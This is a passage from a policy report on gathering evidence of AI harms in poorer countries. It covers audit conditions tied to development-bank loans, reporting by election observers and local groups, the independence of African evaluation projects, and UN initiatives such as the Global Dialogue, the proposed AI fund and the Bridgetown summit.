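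The five conditions leave much of the procedure open. Suppose a development bank lends a health ministry $20 million for software that sets insurance premiums. The process could work like this:

1. Bank staff decide how much harm the software could do. Wrong premiums can cost people their health cover, so they require a full audit. An app that identifies crop disease from photographs might need only a light assessment.
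2. The loan agreement reserves $200,000 for the audit. It gives the auditor access to the formula, the data and later payment records, and sets a date for publication. The ministry puts the same access duties in its contract with the software company.
3. The bank and the ministry choose an auditor with no stake in the software. Neither can dismiss the auditor because of the findings.
4. Before launch, the auditor tests the formula on existing household records and talks to people who will have to pay. The bank holds back part of the loan until it receives the report.
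5. The ministry has 60 days to point out errors, remove personal data and write a reply.
6. On the agreed date, the ministry publishes the report and its reply. If it doesn't, the bank does.
7. A year after launch, the auditor checks who lost cover and whether the ministry fixed the problems. The next payment depends on the answer.

The audit in this example would cost 1% of the loan, about as much as the $194,000 auditing project in Colombia. The same audit would take 40% of a $500,000 grant, so small projects need something cheaper. Eticas and the German agency GIZ have published the method they used for their light assessments, including templates that other groups can reuse.

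Tying money to good practice has worked in science. Many funders require researchers to make their papers free to read, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance passed 80% once funders enforced such rules through grant payments. But judging an audit is much harder than checking whether a paper is free to read. A ministry could technically comply with an audit rule by hiring an undemanding auditor.

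Governments could also avoid the condition by using their own money or borrowing from a less demanding lender. The rule would therefore work best if several large funders adopted it together. A bank may also not want to publish a bad report, since it would reflect badly on the staff who approved the loan. Each bank could publish a schedule of upcoming audits so that outsiders would notice a missing report.

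Withholding money can hurt the people the audit should protect. If the bank stopped the whole health loan because of a faulty formula, clinics might lose medicines. Holding back only the payments for the software would be safer. Most of the audit money might also go to European and American firms, including Eticas. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that people in the regions concerned should have the auditing skills. A funder could encourage this by requiring a local partner in every audit.

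The partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 would be a good place to try the condition. It offers $200 million in grants, model credits and technical help for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want independent evaluation of the systems the partnership funds, and they worry that many services will depend on one company's model after the subsidy ends.

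An audit condition on development bank funding, however well designed, would not cover deepfakes of political candidates, because the banks don't fund them. Evidence about AI harm to elections has to come from other sources.

### Reports from local groups and election observers

Local organisations often hear about harm before journalists do, and they can turn what people experience into evidence. LibTech India, for example, analysed tens of millions of wage payments sent through Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, to people on India's rural jobs programme. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that it documented delays and rejections and broke them down by caste. LibTech studied the payments, which record whether people got their money, rather than the software's code. The payment system isn't necessarily AI, but the same approach could work for an insurance algorithm if the authority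 released its records.

Latin American groups have also worked without full access. Fundación Karisma used only documents to analyse Colombia's system for ranking households for welfare. GobLab keeps a public list of algorithms that the Chilean state uses, so that people know which systems to ask about.

Election observers could include suspected AI-generated clips in the reports they already make. On a short form, they could record what a clip claimed, what language it was in, where it appeared, and whether anyone corrected it before the vote. They could also record what voters did, such as leaving a queue after hearing that a candidate had withdrawn. Observers should save the original file where they can, because detection tools do worse on compressed copies.

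Two independent lists can help estimate how many fakes both groups missed. Suppose fact-checkers record 100 fakes, observers record 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The observers found a fifth of the fact-checkers' fakes. If they also found a fifth of all fakes, there were about 300 in total:

100 × 60 ÷ 20 = 300

The two groups recorded 140 different fakes between them, so an estimated 160 or so went unrecorded. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same famous clips, and it doesn't measure how many votes changed. But an electoral commission would learn much more from it than from a raw count.

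People can't report AI harm if they don't know that AI is involved. The Global Center on AI Governance surveyed 3,095 South Africans and found that around two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. A reporting form should therefore ask what happened, for example whether an official refused a claim without being able to explain why. Specialists can then work out whether an algorithm caused it.

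### Who controls the evidence?

Local researchers may design a test and still need somebody else's permission to run it. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, most of them about how well models work in African languages or in medicine rather than safety in the narrow sense. They rated how freely the African participants could choose, run, repeat and publish their tests. The table gives five examples:

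| Project | What it ran on | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda (speech recognition) | Computing paid for by a foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa (emotional tone of text) | University computers and some rented ones | High |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa (African language model) | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Uhura (questions in African languages) | Company-controlled models and free OpenAI credits | Partial |
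| Kenya's part in the July 2025 joint test | The lead institute's platform | Minimal |

As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, part of this pattern is true by definition, because being able to run a test counts towards independence. The comparison is still useful to funders. A grant that the provider can't withdraw halfway gives researchers more freedom than free credits from the company whose model they are testing. The grant can also be small, since Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on advanced chips.

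Grants create a different dependence. The Global Center's three main projects, including the African Hub, rely on Canadian and British government money. If those governments cut aid as the United States did in 2025, a good part of Africa's research on AI harm could end at once. The centre has also worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. There is no sign that this has changed the centre's findings, but a mix of funders, including African governments, would make it easier for the centre to turn down a company's money.

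Funding from African governments is also risky because a government could use the monitoring equipment to find its critics. The early warning system in the five-point plan, for example, would scan social media, messaging apps and radio for disinformation. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that Uganda's police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared political misuse. It also reports that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's internal systems so that it could delete posts.

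The choice of test questions can be political. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes IndoSafety, an Indonesian safety test that native speakers helped write and check. Its categories include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state ideology. A model should refuse to help someone plan an attack in Papua, where separatists have long fought the state. But a developer who trained the model to avoid those subjects altogether might also stop it from explaining why some Papuans want independence.

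An early warning system would be safer if journalists and election observers ran it instead of a ministry. They could limit it to public posts and messages that people choose to send in, and publish every alert with the reasons for it. Voters could then check whether the system also flagged the ruling party's fakes.

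## Can the United Nations change who sets priorities and who pays?

Local groups can gather evidence of AI harm, but they can't make leading AI countries and companies act on it or pay to gather more. The UN might have a better chance, because almost every country is a member and each has one vote in the General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly created an expert panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern AI. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, has also proposed a fund. The panel and the meeting give poorer countries more of a say, but nothing the UN has created so far requires anyone to pay.

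### What the UN has set up

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the panel and the meeting, and it covers only non-military AI. Guterres described the fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

| | Task | Who takes part | Money | Power |
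|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarises existing research once a year, with shorter briefs | 40 experts, for three years | Existing UN budgets and gifts | Gives evidence but no policy prescriptions |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Meets for up to two days a year | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Existing UN budgets and gifts | Produces a summary that binds nobody |
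| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Would pay for basic AI capacity | Donors, UN bodies and recipients | Seeks $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary money | Would choose which projects to pay for |

The panel that reported the translation errors in Tigrinya has an unusually wide membership. Guterres recommended the 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats. By comparison, nearly half of the AI bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues counted had first authors in the United States. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

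Its first report, in July 2026, covered subjects that the companies' safety frameworks mostly leave out, including human rights, democracy and children's safety. But like Bengio's other report, it summarises existing research, so however many Africans are members, it can include little about harms that nobody has studied.

The Dialogue is mainly for discussion, but it has one task that could affect priorities. The co-chairs of the next meeting, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, must consult governments and try to agree on "priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to create both bodies. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people.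 Few countries that small have had a similar role in setting the AI agenda.

The same review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Until then, both depend on an organisation that is short of money. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January of "imminent financial collapse", citing record unpaid contributions from member states. The resolution encourages donors to pay travel costs for people from developing countries, so their attendance depends partly on donations.

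### What the fund would buy

The proposed fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity obtain computing power, data, trained people, and models they can adapt. It would also help them write national AI strategies, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. Guterres's report estimates that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one level, from "AI nascent" to "AI experimenters", in two to four years.

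Most recipients would probably be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. These groups include 92 countries, so an even split would give each $11 million to $33 million. The lower total is about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 alone.

Most of this money would help countries use AI, which is what many governments in the Global South ask for. Some would help with safety by training regulators and legislators to write effective rules, as proposed in the report. Setting aside 1% of the fund for local harms could make it more useful against them. This would provide $10 million to $30 million, enough to run one to three testing institutes of average size for a year.

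The report also recommends independent evaluations of the projects and an annual public account of their results, similar to what Galdon Clavell and Magaard want from development funders. But the proposed payments would depend on milestones in AI capacity, so a government could earn its next payment by opening a computing centre without letting anyone inspect the algorithms its ministries already use.

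Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lowest rate or $2 trillion at the highest. The report compares these donations to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other countries made that charge a compulsory tax, whereas platforms could stop donating at any time.

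The fund has made little visible progress. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists a milestone on AI financing as completed, but the milestone was only to submit Guterres's report. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, he was still proposing the fund. His report warned that several earlier announcements of AI funding had not identified a source. It discussed the $60 billion African fund from Kigali in this context, and added that even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still be left out.

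### Who came to Geneva?

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official figures of more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. All 193 UN members were entitled to attend, and some accounts mistakenly give that as the number that took part.

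Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, allAfrica reports. He probably meant a narrower set of talks, because taken literally, his statement would leave only 52 delegations with any experience. That is surely too few, since the Kigali declaration alone lists 52 African signatories, and most of Europe and much of Asia had joined other initiatives.

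In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD principles and the Bletchley declaration. It found that seven wealthy countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. If the 163 delegations in Geneva all represented UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of those 118 countries attended.

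The Dialogue included many countries that the earlier initiatives had left out, but it gave each of them little time to speak. If every delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken just over eight hours. Signing a declaration that others have drafted doesn't give a country much influence either, so the number of countries that take part or sign doesn't measure who shapes the result.

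### Who writes the standards?

Costa Rica's science minister co-chaired the session on safety. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure, which languages they cover, and which institutions count as competent to certify safety. She noted that in 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and the rest of the world 13.

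She proposed that before the 2027 meeting, countries should agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests. Governments could keep their own laws but use one another's evidence. This would help a country with few specialists, because its regulator could rely on a test done in Kenya or Brazil instead of repeating it.

Agreeing on shared terms is difficult. In the same session, Syed Ahmed, of the Indian technology company Infosys, described an attempt to use AI to match up different AI rules. Both the EU's AI Act and an international technical standard require "transparency". By his account, the standard requires a model that people can explain, while the Act requires records such as system logs, so a company could satisfy one without satisfying the other.

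Risk categories also affect which harms get attention. Okolo and Raji compare the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by how serious their risks are, with the African Union's strategy, which sorts risks by type. The African list includes environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, and threats to African values, such as misinformation and loss of indigenous knowledge. If a UN classification started from the European scheme, African governments might have to argue for each of these risks separately.

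The session's other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay, heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society. She told delegates that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable, and it is not safe".

### Governments and everyone else

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

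A UN process may not correct the neglect of local harms, because giving Southern governments more influence may produce more data centres and training courses without producing more audits. The critics who want audits mostly belong to civil society groups, which can speak at the Dialogue but have no vote in the General Assembly. Elections, which most of the debate omits, illustrate the problem, since governments have mixed motives on that subject.

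Some civil society groups asked for a much bigger change than either audits or training. Before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called the emerging AI order illegitimate. It argued that the South supplies badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without the power to shape it. The two coalitions made five demands:

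- End the extraction of labour and natural resources for AI on these terms.
- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI.
- Hold companies to account for harm in their supply chains.
- Design rules for data that make the world more equal.
- Invest in public computing power for the whole world.

Under the principle of differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate negotiations, every country has a duty to act, but countries that did more to cause the problem and have more money owe more. Applied to AI, the principle would make financial help an obligation rather than a gift. It suits some AI harms better than others. The United States and China could reasonably pay for safeguards on models built there, but a ministry elsewhere that chose a faulty insurance formula should not be able to pass the whole cost to them.

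The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points of agreement from the co-chairs' summary. They recognise AI's promise and risks, call for "sustained investment" to close gaps between countries, support human rights and the protection of children, and ask for more cooperation. None of them specifies who should pay, although the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, had told the meeting that commitments need financing and measurable progress.

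CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request from other groups that the summary include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The list covers both everyday abuses by governments and catastrophic misuse, so at least some critics of the present agenda want to broaden it without giving up work on extreme risks.

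### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It was much smaller than the Dialogue, with about 150 people expected in person or online, including AI executives and heads of safety institutes. The UN expected pledges but did not plan to negotiate an agreement there.

Guterres asked governments to develop a risk-management framework within a year, with independent oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply these measures. Global Issues reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

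Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which could fill some gaps in existing incident databases. But if governments only have to report on advanced models, those databases still won't include a miscalculated insurance premium in Kenya.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists give countries access to basic computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Both are appeals to others rather than pledges, and Xinhua reports no amount, named donor or schedule.

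Regional pools could support safety work as well as product development. A Caribbean university could use one to run an open model and test it in local creoles without buying its own chips. The researchers, like those in the African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, would be more independent if no AI company could withdraw their computing time.

### Would a kill switch help Barbados?

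Mottley made the most specific demand in Bridgetown. Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that it "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents (AI systems that act on their own) hacked a Barbadian bank.

The American government already has something like this power, as its June order against two Anthropic models showed. Mottley's proposal would give a small state a similar power within its own territory.

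A switch could stop a faulty system that a Barbadian hospital or ministry was using. It would do much less against the attack on a bank, because the agent might be running on a computer in another country. It also wouldn't work on an open model that people had already downloaded. Compensation would cover more of these cases, but Barbados would need to prove which model caused the harm and get a court to enforce the claim.

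Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse the condition and lose very little business. Caribbean countries would have more bargaining power if they all put the same clause in their contracts. They would also need a backup for any service they switched off, since a hospital that relies on a model might not manage without it.

### The calls from Norway, Finland and France

Two narrower initiatives have attracted support more quickly than the fund. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued one of them, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, Telecompaper's report on Bridgetown, mentions the call.

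France's Paris Call also involves companies. In Bridgetown, President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

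Signing a statement about controlling frontier models is easier than paying for computing centres in 92 countries, which may explain some of the difference in support. Companies also have their own reasons to worry about extreme risks. Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman appealed to the UN for action in September, with Altman warning that people "could lose control of the future to AI". The UN is therefore a forum for well-known executives who want to draw attention to extreme risks, as well as for people who think the field neglects present harm. The executives need less help to get a hearing than a welfare claimant in Colombia does.

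Participants in Bridgetown raised both agendas. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, and they also asked for stronger institutions in the Global South. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up.

### Could any of this become binding?

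The United States has shown limited interest in the UN process. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, where he or she emphasised adoption and economic growth, and the UN expected a senior US diplomat in Bridgetown. It also runs its own initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. China has gone ahead with the World AI Cooperation Organization that Li Qiang proposed, and 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by August. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that few of the signatories were African and none were Western.

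Smaller countries can join more than one of these. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica in late June, less than two weeks before their representatives helped lead the UN meeting in Geneva. But a foreign ministry with one or two AI specialists will struggle to follow the UN, Washington and Shanghai at the same time.

Participants in the same discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models. Several still thought the Geneva meeting had been worthwhile, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance.

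The change of secretary-general in January 2027 could also affect these efforts. The General Assembly mandated the panel and the Dialogue, so a successor can't simply drop them. But the risk framework and the fund are Guterres's proposals, and his one-year deadline falls almost eleven months after he leaves. The next secretary-general may have other priorities, or may find it easier to raise money than he did.

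A voluntary framework can still have effects if a large market adopts it, as happened with the companies' own safety frameworks. Macron has suggested making agreement with the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. If Europe did this, companies would probably comply, but Europe would also decide which principles mattered most. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria have more than a quarter of the world's people, so a condition they imposed together would be hard to ignore. They would first have to agree on what to ask for, which they could do at the talks on priorities in May 2027.
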